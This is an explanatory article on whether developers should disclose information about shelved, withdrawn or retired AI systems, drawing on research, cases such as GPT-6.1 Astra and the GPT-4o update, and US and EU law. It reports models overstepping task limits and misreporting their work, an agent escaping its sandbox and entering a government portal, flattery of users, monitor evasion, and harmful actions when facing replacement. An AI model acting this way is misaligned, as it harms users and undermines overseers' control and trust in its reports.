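# Whether information about discontinued AI systems should be disclosed

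## What it means to discontinue an AI system

To discontinue an AI system means to stop developing, releasing or using it, for any reason. Companies and public bodies do this routinely, often because a newer or cheaper system is available, and sometimes because the system caused harm or seemed likely to. There is no settled view on whether they should then tell the public that the system existed, what it could do, what it did, or why they stopped it.

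The question of what outsiders should be told about a discontinued AI system is clearest when a company trains a model, finds a fault in its own tests and never releases the model. No customer has used it, no outside researcher can test it, and people outside the company don't know there is anything to ask about unless someone inside speaks up. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dropped the October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company cancelled it because the model tended to overstep the limits of its tasks and did not always give a true account of its actions. OpenAI disclosed this publicly, but another company might have let the launch date pass without explanation.

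### Kinds of discontinuation

Researchers define the abandonment of AI systems differently. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes non-development, a decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. Abandonment in this sense can happen at any stage, from early data collection to years after launch, and is neither good nor bad in itself. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson et al., 2024) limits the term to a decision "from above" (by owners, vendors, purchasers or governance bodies) to discontinue a harmful system, usually after pressure from people below. It distinguishes abandonment from repair, which keeps the system and improves it. The broader definition is more useful for questions of disclosure, because a system that a company drops purely to save money may still have had capabilities that outsiders would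 want to know about.

A *shelved* system is one that its developer stops before public release. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, but other models with the same version number were not. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software, and sells GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

A *withdrawn* system has been released to users and then taken out of use because of a fault, a harm or an order. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay off Twitter in March 2016, within a day of launch, after users steered it into posting racist messages.

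*Retirement* is the ordinary end of a model's service, usually because a newer model replaces it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a retirement schedule and gives customers at least 60 days' notice. Once it has announced a model's retirement, it calls the model *deprecated*. New customers can no longer get a deprecated model, but existing customers can use it until the retirement date, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 28 October 2025 and retired the model on 19 February 2026.

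A developer may also suspend work on a system but intend to resume it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the higher of two cybersecurity levels in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model can reach it by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human involvement. At that level, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified matching safeguards, as Help Net Security explains. The August pause covered only some of the work, and OpenAI said it would eventually release the model,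 according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The phased release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

Finally, a public body can cancel a system that it runs or has commissioned. In August 2020 the UK Home Office scrapped a tool that sorted visa applications by risk, after campaigners brought a legal challenge. A public body can also ban a system for its own use only, and the system can keep running for other customers. Semafor also reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, an Anthropic model, on the day GPT-6 Astra was released.

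These kinds overlap, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which one applies. A suspension that nobody lifts becomes a shelving without further announcement. Even a decision that a company explains publicly can be hard to classify. For example, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* and UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* are about the same event.

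Outsiders also see some kinds of discontinuation far more often than others. Chappidi and Singh searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies that held 2,109 entries in October 2025. A keyword search for terms such as suspensions and removals returned 143 cases. They excluded 52, including cases where the operator had only updated the system or had brought it back, and kept 91. In 77 of these (85%), the organisation had stopped the system after deployment. Only about 5% ended at the proposal stage and another 5% in a pilot. The database depends on public reports, which seldom cover systems that were never used outside the organisation, so these figures reflect how visible each kind of discontinuation is much more than how often it happens. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners anonymously to learn about projects too immature to have made the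 news.

### What remains after a system stops

A trained model usually still exists after it is discontinued, although the word "discontinued" suggests that it is gone. A model consists of its *weights*, the numbers it acquired in training. Switching off public access does not change the weights, and whoever holds them can run the model again.

Companies retire models they could keep because of the cost of serving them. Anthropic states in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Storing the files is a far smaller burden, so Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model can also remain available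 to the public. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it open to paying subscribers, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The promise does not cover a model that Anthropic trained, tested and dropped without releasing it or using it much internally. Its time limit is also a weakness. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi relays the objection that the promise ends if the company does, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that event. Anthropic also promises to write a report on each model when it is deprecated, including an interview with the model about its development and use. It commits to preserving that report, but not to publishing it.

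Once a developer has published a model's weights, no one can fully withdraw the model, because other people have copies on their own machines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for caution when he delayed an open model in July 2025. He wrote in a post, reported by Samaa TV, that the company could not pull the weights back once they were out.

A model can also stay in *internal deployment*, meaning use inside the company that made it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes from OpenAI's documentation that the company used its GPT-6.2 models internally. Staff may go on using a model that the company decides not to release, and a model without customers can still affect the outside world. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent that was in training and supposedly cut off from the internet got around the block and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint,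 monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release, presumably to guard against this sort of event.

A developer rarely builds a model from nothing, because the training data, code, tests and know-how from a shelved model are available for its successor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, nearly two months after it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. A release comes with a *system card*, which describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding in the GPT-6.2 system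 card that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

That sounds related to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was how the model communicated with users about its work. It may be a remnant of the same problem, a much milder problem, or a coincidence. The passage's only comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the previous released version, so we can't tell which. A comparison with the shelved model would help, so people outside the company have a practical interest in a product they will never use. System cards normally appear at release, so a model that tests too badly to be released normally doesn't get one.

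### What to tell, whom to tell and when

Disclosure about a discontinued system can range from the fact that it existed to a full technical file. Even its existence can stay hidden, because developers' lists for customers need not mention shelved models. Anthropic's status list, for example, covers publicly released models.

"The model reached the critical level" is a claim about capability. Test results let another expert check that claim if they include the scores, the test conditions and the number of attempts. An account of incidents adds what the system did, in use or in testing, that it should not have done.

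Chappidi and Singh sort the reasons they found for discontinuing AI systems into six groups: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, technical problems in development, organisational dynamics, lack of resources, and legal concerns. Several of these usually contribute to the decision. For example, a firm might drop a hiring tool because the dataset was too small, the executive who backed the tool had left, and the lawyers were worried about discrimination claims. If the firm then announces that it stopped the tool out of concern for fairness, the statement is partly true but misleading.

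Two further items get less attention. One is what happened to the weights, which the developer may have deleted, stored, kept running internally or already published. The other is who was affected, such as people whose visa applications were sorted by a faulty tool. A model shelved in the laboratory may not have affected anyone, though one that escaped during testing could have.

The audience for a disclosure matters as much as its content. *Public disclosure* is publication to anyone. *Confidential disclosure* goes to vetted experts who may not pass the information on, or to an *overseeing body*, meaning a regulator, government institute, court, legislature or appointed auditor with authority over the developer or operator. Affected persons are a separate audience with narrower needs. Someone who was refused a visa needs to know that a tool had a part in the decision and how to get a review,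 but has little use for benchmark scores. Outside evaluators need nearly the opposite. thezvi reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the firm Irregular both tested GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capabilities. A developer could in principle give evaluators the same access to a model it has decided to shelve.

The remaining choice is when to disclose. OpenAI reported the training incident of 20 September five days later, but it took longer in another case. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent set to research government health spending gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Australian authorities later criticised the company for taking almost three months to report this, according to UA.News. The portal held aggregated figures and was separate from individual claims, so the direct damage was probably limited. The criticism is still valid, because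 the owner of a breached system can't respond to a breach it doesn't know about. In other situations, there are decent reasons for *delayed disclosure* (publication after a fixed period or once a stated condition is met), most obviously when a security flaw hasn't been repaired.

A developer can decide separately whether to disclose each piece of information about a discontinued system. Suppose a developer stops a model because tests show that it can break into well-defended computer systems. The developer can publish that reason but withhold the attacks that the model devised and the training method that produced the capability. Readers then learn why the work stopped, without attackers learning how to repeat it. The method is an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Publishing the reason is much less hazardous, although rivals would learn from it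 that the capability is within reach.

Real disclosures are often partial. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the newspaper's report did not identify the two evaluations. A reader of that report knows what kind of fault OpenAI found but cannot judge how large it was.

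There are three broad positions on how to make these choices. The first is that a developer should, as a rule, publish the fact that it stopped a system and its reasons, and withhold only details that would help someone do harm. The second is that a developer should stay silent unless it has a specific reason to speak, because the information may spread the danger or cause *destabilisation* (public disorder, a market shock, or a faster race between developers or states). The third is that the developer should first give an overseeing body a full account in confidence, and that body should decide what the public learns and when.

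## What has been disclosed about discontinued systems so far

Much of what the public knows about discontinued AI systems came from journalists, campaigners, courts and auditors. The organisations that stopped the systems often commented only afterwards, and some never did. In recent years a few developers have begun to announce when they discontinue a system and explain why, although they choose which facts to include.

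### How discontinued systems come to light

Three groups of researchers have collected enough cases to look for patterns. *The Fall of an Algorithm* follows 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, including chatbots, hiring tools, and software for exam grading and policing. The researchers looked for cases in academic articles, three incident databases and conversations with experts, and searched specifically for some outside the United States and Europe. They kept those with enough public documents to build a timeline. In 24 of the 40, at least one organisation had abandoned the system by the time the researchers wrote the paper.

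In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked only at the public sector. Working for the Data Justice Lab, a research group in Cardiff, they asked experts for examples and searched news coverage and official documents during 2020. They found 61 cancelled or paused systems, 33 of them in North America. They classed 18 of these as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, although some of the police forces involved may already have tried the technology. They then studied 12 systems in depth and interviewed 23 people.

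Chappidi and Singh combined their search of the AIAAIC Repository, which produced 91 abandoned systems, with a survey of people who build AI.

Many of the campaigns in *The Fall of an Algorithm* began when somebody discovered that a system existed. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen, for over a year before a report revealed it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University then filed a records request and learned that the city had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods concerned. Some owners withheld information even under pressure. Jordan's government, for example, refused to release the poverty indicators that an algorithm used to allocate cash assistance, and the algorithm was still running when the researchers finished their work.

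Redden and colleagues found that the public often first learned of a government trial from news coverage. Of the 31 systems that public bodies cancelled after putting them into use, 17 had attracted investigative or critical coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Few of the governments kept a public register of their systems, so the researchers had to spend a lot of time finding them.

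Publicity doesn't always stop a system quickly. Australia's automated system for recovering welfare debts, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. But early notice sometimes lets critics act before a system does harm. *The Fall of an Algorithm* gives the example of an algorithm that Missouri proposed for home care. Legal aid groups, outside researchers and home care nurses worked together to estimate how such an algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.

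### What owners explain and what they put right

In most of the successful campaigns, the owner stopped the system by choice, without a court order or a new law. Relatively few owners then published their reasons, though the researchers don't give a count. Owners who gave reasons often named the harm the algorithm had caused. Because the researchers chose well-documented cases, explanations are probably rarer among abandoned systems in general. The researchers suspect that some published reasons are incomplete, because shareholder pressure or poor financial forecasts may have contributed too.

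Public bodies can do better than this by inviting scrutiny. The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and the review informed its decision to drop the system. Redden and colleagues recommend that other public bodies commission independent reviews too.

Owners have done even less about the decisions their systems had already made. In most cases where an algorithm had been in use, *The Fall of an Algorithm* found no sign that the owner went back over past results. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody screened the rejected résumés again or reopened the closed child welfare investigations. There were a few exceptions. British exam boards withdrew an algorithm's A-level grades and revised them using teachers' assessments. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family falsely accused of benefits fraud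 because of an algorithm. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position got nothing.

In each of these exceptions, the people affected already knew they had lost something. A student knows her grade, and a patient notices when a carer stops coming. But a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software ranked her application. She can't ask for a second look unless the employer tells her about the tool, and an employer that quietly drops a faulty tool has little reason to tell her.

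An announcement that a system has ended can also mislead people about whether it is still running. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, another predictive policing product, and a month later its maker changed its name to Geolitica. Public records requests showed that the company had contracts, many previously undisclosed, with dozens of American cities. In 2023 a larger firm, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's technology and was still maintaining versions of the software when the researchers wrote.

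Chappidi and Singh excluded several cases from their count for similar reasons. Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, after an incident but continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, removed facial analysis from its product and kept the rest. Someone who read only the first announcement in either case could easily have thought the whole system had been discontinued.

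### What the public record misses

Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 abandonments that Chappidi and Singh found in the repository, while a lack of resources contributed to only four. These figures are not strong evidence that organisations drop AI systems for ethical reasons, because the repository records incidents and controversies. A project that ran out of money without causing either is unlikely to appear in it.

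Redden and colleagues also relied largely on public sources, but their results differed. The most common factor in their 61 cases was an agency's doubt about whether the system worked, which appeared 31 times, while official concern about privacy, fairness or bias appeared 13 times. Part of the difference probably comes from who kept the records, since governments have auditors and legislatures that ask whether a system was worth the money and publish some of what they find.

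To look beyond the public record, Chappidi and Singh surveyed practitioners recruited through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. They received 36 complete responses and discarded eight from people with no relevant role. The remaining 28 practitioners described 12 abandoned projects. Nine of these had stopped at stages from defining the problem to evaluating the model, two during retraining, and only one in deployment.

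Respondents also described five projects that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't. Across all 17 projects, technical problems in development were a factor in 14 and ethical concerns in three. One abandoned project was an in-house language model meant to compete with commercial ones, which reached the evaluation stage. Outsiders know about it only because a respondent described it anonymously.

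The 12 projects are a small sample reported by volunteers, and Chappidi and Singh note that respondents were readier to report projects that continued, so comparing the 12 with the 91 can't show that most abandonment happens early. The survey does show that organisations sometimes stop systems early for practical reasons, and that the public databases record few of these cases. Whether any of the unrecorded systems are dangerous can't be determined from the survey. Most of the projects in it were ordinary business software, such as a tool for summarising engineers' notifications, and the public loses little by not hearing about them.

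Most respondents also reported no set process for deciding whether to go ahead with an AI system. An organisation that decides informally may have no written explanation to disclose, so someone who asks two years later why a project ended might get an honest guess.

None of these studies looks separately at the most capable AI models, which only a few companies build. For these models, individual cases are better evidence than counts, although the first of the four cases below is an older and much simpler system.

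### Amazon's hiring tool

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built and then dropped a tool for rating job applicants. Five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously, said that Amazon began the work in 2014 and wanted software that would give each applicant one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the software was not treating male and female applicants for technical jobs equally.

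According to the sources, Amazon had trained its models on résumés received over ten years, mostly from men, so the models learned to favour applications that resembled those. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards those terms, but it couldn't be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

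Amazon contributed very little to this account. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The anonymous sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute this. The two versions are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters to anyone who applied for a job at Amazon in those years. The company published neither test results nor the number of applicants whose résumés went through the tool.

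Reuters reported the fault about three years after Amazon discovered it. Meanwhile, other employers were buying or building similar tools without knowing what Amazon had learned. Since 2018 the case has become a standard example of how a model trained on past decisions can repeat the bias in them. The explanation was useful to other developers, and it is hard to see how anyone could have used it to do harm. Publishing it mainly hurt Amazon's reputation.

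### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI itself explained why it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company released the update on 25 April 2025. Within days, users were posting examples of the model flattering them, praising bad ideas and, in one case, approving of a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI published two explanations of the GPT-4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April), acknowledged that the update had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed this to too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May), went into much more detail.

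The second explanation depends on how OpenAI tunes a model. The company scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a new source of scores: users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of replies. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI judged that the new scores, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main scoring system that had been keeping flattery under control.

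The post also described how OpenAI came to release the update. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its release checks, and it released the update because the results were good. It called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to announce future updates, even those it considered minor, along with their known limitations.

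OpenAI's explanation of why it stopped the system is the most informative of the four cases. It describes the fault, the likely cause, the warning the company overlooked and the changes it planned. Other developers that train on user feedback could check their own models for the same fault. But OpenAI left out the test scores, the size of the trial and any estimate of how many people had followed bad advice, so nobody outside the company could judge how serious the damage was.

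The circumstances made this sort of openness easier. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and evidence of the fault had spread across social media before OpenAI commented, so the company couldn't realistically stay silent. The fault was also embarrassing but not dangerous to describe. When a model fails private tests because it is too good at breaking into computers, the public hasn't seen the problem, and describing it could be dangerous.

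### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Few people outside OpenAI could have known about the model's faults, so the company could have stayed silent more easily than it could with GPT-4o.

Jain disclosed the reasons in general terms. In testing, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better than before at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means giving up before a task is complete. Jain described a tension between these results, because an agent trained to push through obstacles may also push through limits its user has set. This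 is useful for other developers to know, because they are also trying to build agents that finish long tasks.

According to Digital Trends, OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline and continue refining the underlying model, which implies that it kept the weights. Some press coverage was much blunter than Jain had been, as the title of Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) shows.

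Rai, Mint and Digital Trends give no scores, no count of the tests and no rate at which GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions. OpenAI publishes much more about a released model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its predecessor, has over 20 pages on alignment. They include tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings, and deceives users in coding tasks or when its search tool is broken. These tests cover areas close to those in which GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. The pages also include evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

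OpenAI has continued to publish such results for its other models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released four weeks after the shelving, covers the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and has sections on several of the same tests. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and includes a page headed "Blocker Deception".

It is unclear whether OpenAI has published any test results for GPT-6.1 Astra itself. The website that hosts these cards describes its subject as "deployed AI systems", which would not include a shelved model. Comparisons at the launch of GPT-6.2 also omitted GPT-6.1 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI compared the new Sol model with GPT-6.1 Sol, which it had released, but compared the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra.

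A simple explanation for this gap is that OpenAI had no release to write a card for. Reluctance to publish bad news is a weaker explanation, because the GPT-6.2 card contains plenty of bad news. As thezvi notes, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some kinds of monitoring and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI also reported that, before it adjusted the new models, their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had declined.

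The missing scores would help outsiders judge OpenAI's standards as well as the model. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders don't know what the bar is. GPT-6.2 Astra met it even though it sometimes failed to report known obstacles. Comparable figures for the shelved model would show roughly how much of this behaviour OpenAI will accept in a model it releases.

### Claude Opus 3 and the retirement interviews

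Retired models raise fewer questions than shelved ones because people outside the company have already used them. Anthropic's promised report on each deprecated model could still add to what the public knows, because it is meant to include the company's analysis of the deployment as well as the interview.

Anthropic gives four reasons for its November 2025 commitments. One is safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models have taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it, and Anthropic thinks a gentler retirement process might make this less likely. The other reasons are that users become attached to particular models, that researchers can learn from old ones, and, most speculatively, that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic does not list informing the public about how a model had performed as a reason.

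Anthropic ran a pilot interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 and published a short summary. The model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. In response, Anthropic wrote a standard protocol and put up a support page.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic published one passage from the interviews, in which the model said it hoped its "spark" would endure in some form. Anthropic also reported that the model had shown interest in writing outside its conversations with users, and set up a newsletter for its essays, planned to run weekly for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

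Anthropic's announcement did not include the full interview transcripts or the analysis of the deployment, and it is not clear that the company has released any of its retirement reports in full. The public has been able to read Opus 3's essays, but the announcement does not describe how people used the model during its 22 months on the market, what went wrong or how often.

The interviews wouldn't fill this gap even if Anthropic published every word. A language model doesn't normally retain its past conversations with users, so it can't report on them. Anthropic's staff told Opus 3 about its deployment and then recorded its response. The company also warns that the context of an interview can bias the answers. Anthropic's own analysis is the valuable part of the report for someone interested in the model's safety record.

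Anthropic's decision to keep Opus 3 available is more useful than a report because outside researchers can run their own tests on the retired model and compare it with newer ones, rather than rely on the company's account. Paying subscribers can use the model, and others can apply for API access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

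### Transparency about models still in service

How much a developer can disclose about a discontinued model depends partly on what it recorded and published while the model was in use. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on how much they publish about the large general-purpose models they sell. A company gets one point for each item of information it makes public, up to 100.

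The average score was 37 in the first edition, in October 2023. It rose to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit information directly, and fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Some of the fall comes from a harder test and a different group of companies. The 2025 edition added questions about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Even so, an average of 40 means that the typical company withheld more than half of the information the researchers looked for.

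The index rates each company's flagship model, so a company loses no points for disclosing nothing about a discontinued model. The first two editions gave a point for publishing a deprecation policy, but a company could earn it by telling customers how much notice they would get.

How people use models and what effects the models have were among the subjects companies disclosed least about in 2025. This information is hard to reconstruct later. If a company doesn't track the harm a model causes while customers are using it, any report it has promised to publish after retiring the model will be thin.

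## What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to publish information when they release a model. A developer that shelves a model before release therefore has to tell the public almost nothing, though it may have to file a confidential report with a regulator. Developers have more duties for systems that reached users, because they had to create records while the system was on the market and must keep some of them for years.

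The main laws on the largest models come from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template that the three state laws share. All three apply to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the laws' duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only California's law was in force when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

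### Frontier models in three American states

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

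Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A company can therefore use a model internally for months, send it to outside testers and then drop it without having to publish a report.

The law reaches unreleased models through two confidential channels. The first covers risks from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must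 also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The bias in Amazon's hiring tool would have fallen far short of this standard.

Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier version of the California bill that had a provision on publishing these assessments. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, later amendments removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries. The final act also exempts the summaries from public records requests, on the ground that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

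The second channel is for *critical safety incidents*, which a developer must report to the same office within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most types of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer has to report this only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

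The duty to report incidents continues after a model is retired. It covers any of a developer's frontier models, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing one. If someone stole the weights of a model retired five years earlier and used them to hurt people, the developer would still have to report it. The public would probably learn little from the report, because incident reports are also exempt from records requests. From 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report, but its information about incidents must be anonymised and combined.

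SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as those concerns permit. The redaction clause doesn't apply to the confidential summaries, but developers can still leave a lot out when they summarize.

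New York and Illinois have copied most of this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California require identical transparency reports. The table shows where the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) differ from California's law.

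| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Who can change the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer | The developer, with the regulator's agreement | The developer, with the regulator's agreement |
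| How long developers keep the unredacted text of published documents | Five years | Five years | Five years |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | As in New York |
| First annual report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

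New York's original act had a longer retention rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual independent audit, with a summary report that the developer would have kept for the life of the model plus five years. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced the whole article and removed both the audit and the retention rule. Pozza, Scott and White confirm in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amended text is final.

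New York's remaining requirement is that developers keep the unredacted text for five years, regardless of when deployment ends. The act doesn't specify when the five years begin, but they probably begin at publication. In that case, a developer that released a model in 2027 and retired it in 2033 could already have discarded the passages it redacted from the original report.

Illinois kept a rule tied to deployment, which requires a developer to retain the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. It is unclear how this applies to a model that the developer never deployed. The auditor may still come across such a model, because the auditor checks each year whether the developer sent its internal-use summaries and can see whatever is reasonably necessary to do so. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving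 it. If the auditor found that the developer had failed to report on a shelved model, some trace of that finding could reach the public.

New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It would not cover a model that a company trained and used only at its California offices and then shelved. But the office that enforces the law, within the state's Department of Financial Services, can consider further reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so it could ask for more information about shelved models without a new statute.

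All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The prohibition applies to voluntary announcements too. A company doesn't have to announce that it has shelved a model, but if it does, it can't lie about that risk.

### Released models and high-risk systems in the European Union

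Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of an AI system before its developer puts it on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. After that, the Act sets different rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for *high-risk systems*, which include many tools for hiring, education, public benefits and policing.

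Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. Under the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must have documentation of such things as a model's design, size and distribution ready when it puts the model on the market. It must keep earlier versions of this documentation until ten years after the model's market release. Retiring the model doesn't shorten or restart this period, so a developer that retires a model after two years must keep those versions for another eight.

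The public has no right to see the file, though the code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it. Companies that build products on the model receive part of the file, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request items that are strictly necessary for its work. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep trade secrets and other confidential information to themselves. Redaction matters less in the EU than in the United States, because most of the file goes to readers who must keep it confidential.

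The code applies earlier to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*. A signatory's safety framework must take account of models it is still developing or using internally, and the signatory must run light evaluations throughout a model's life. It may also have to review the framework after a near miss with one of its models. But the full risk assessment is due before the model goes on the market, so a company that shelves a model early enough may never have to complete one.

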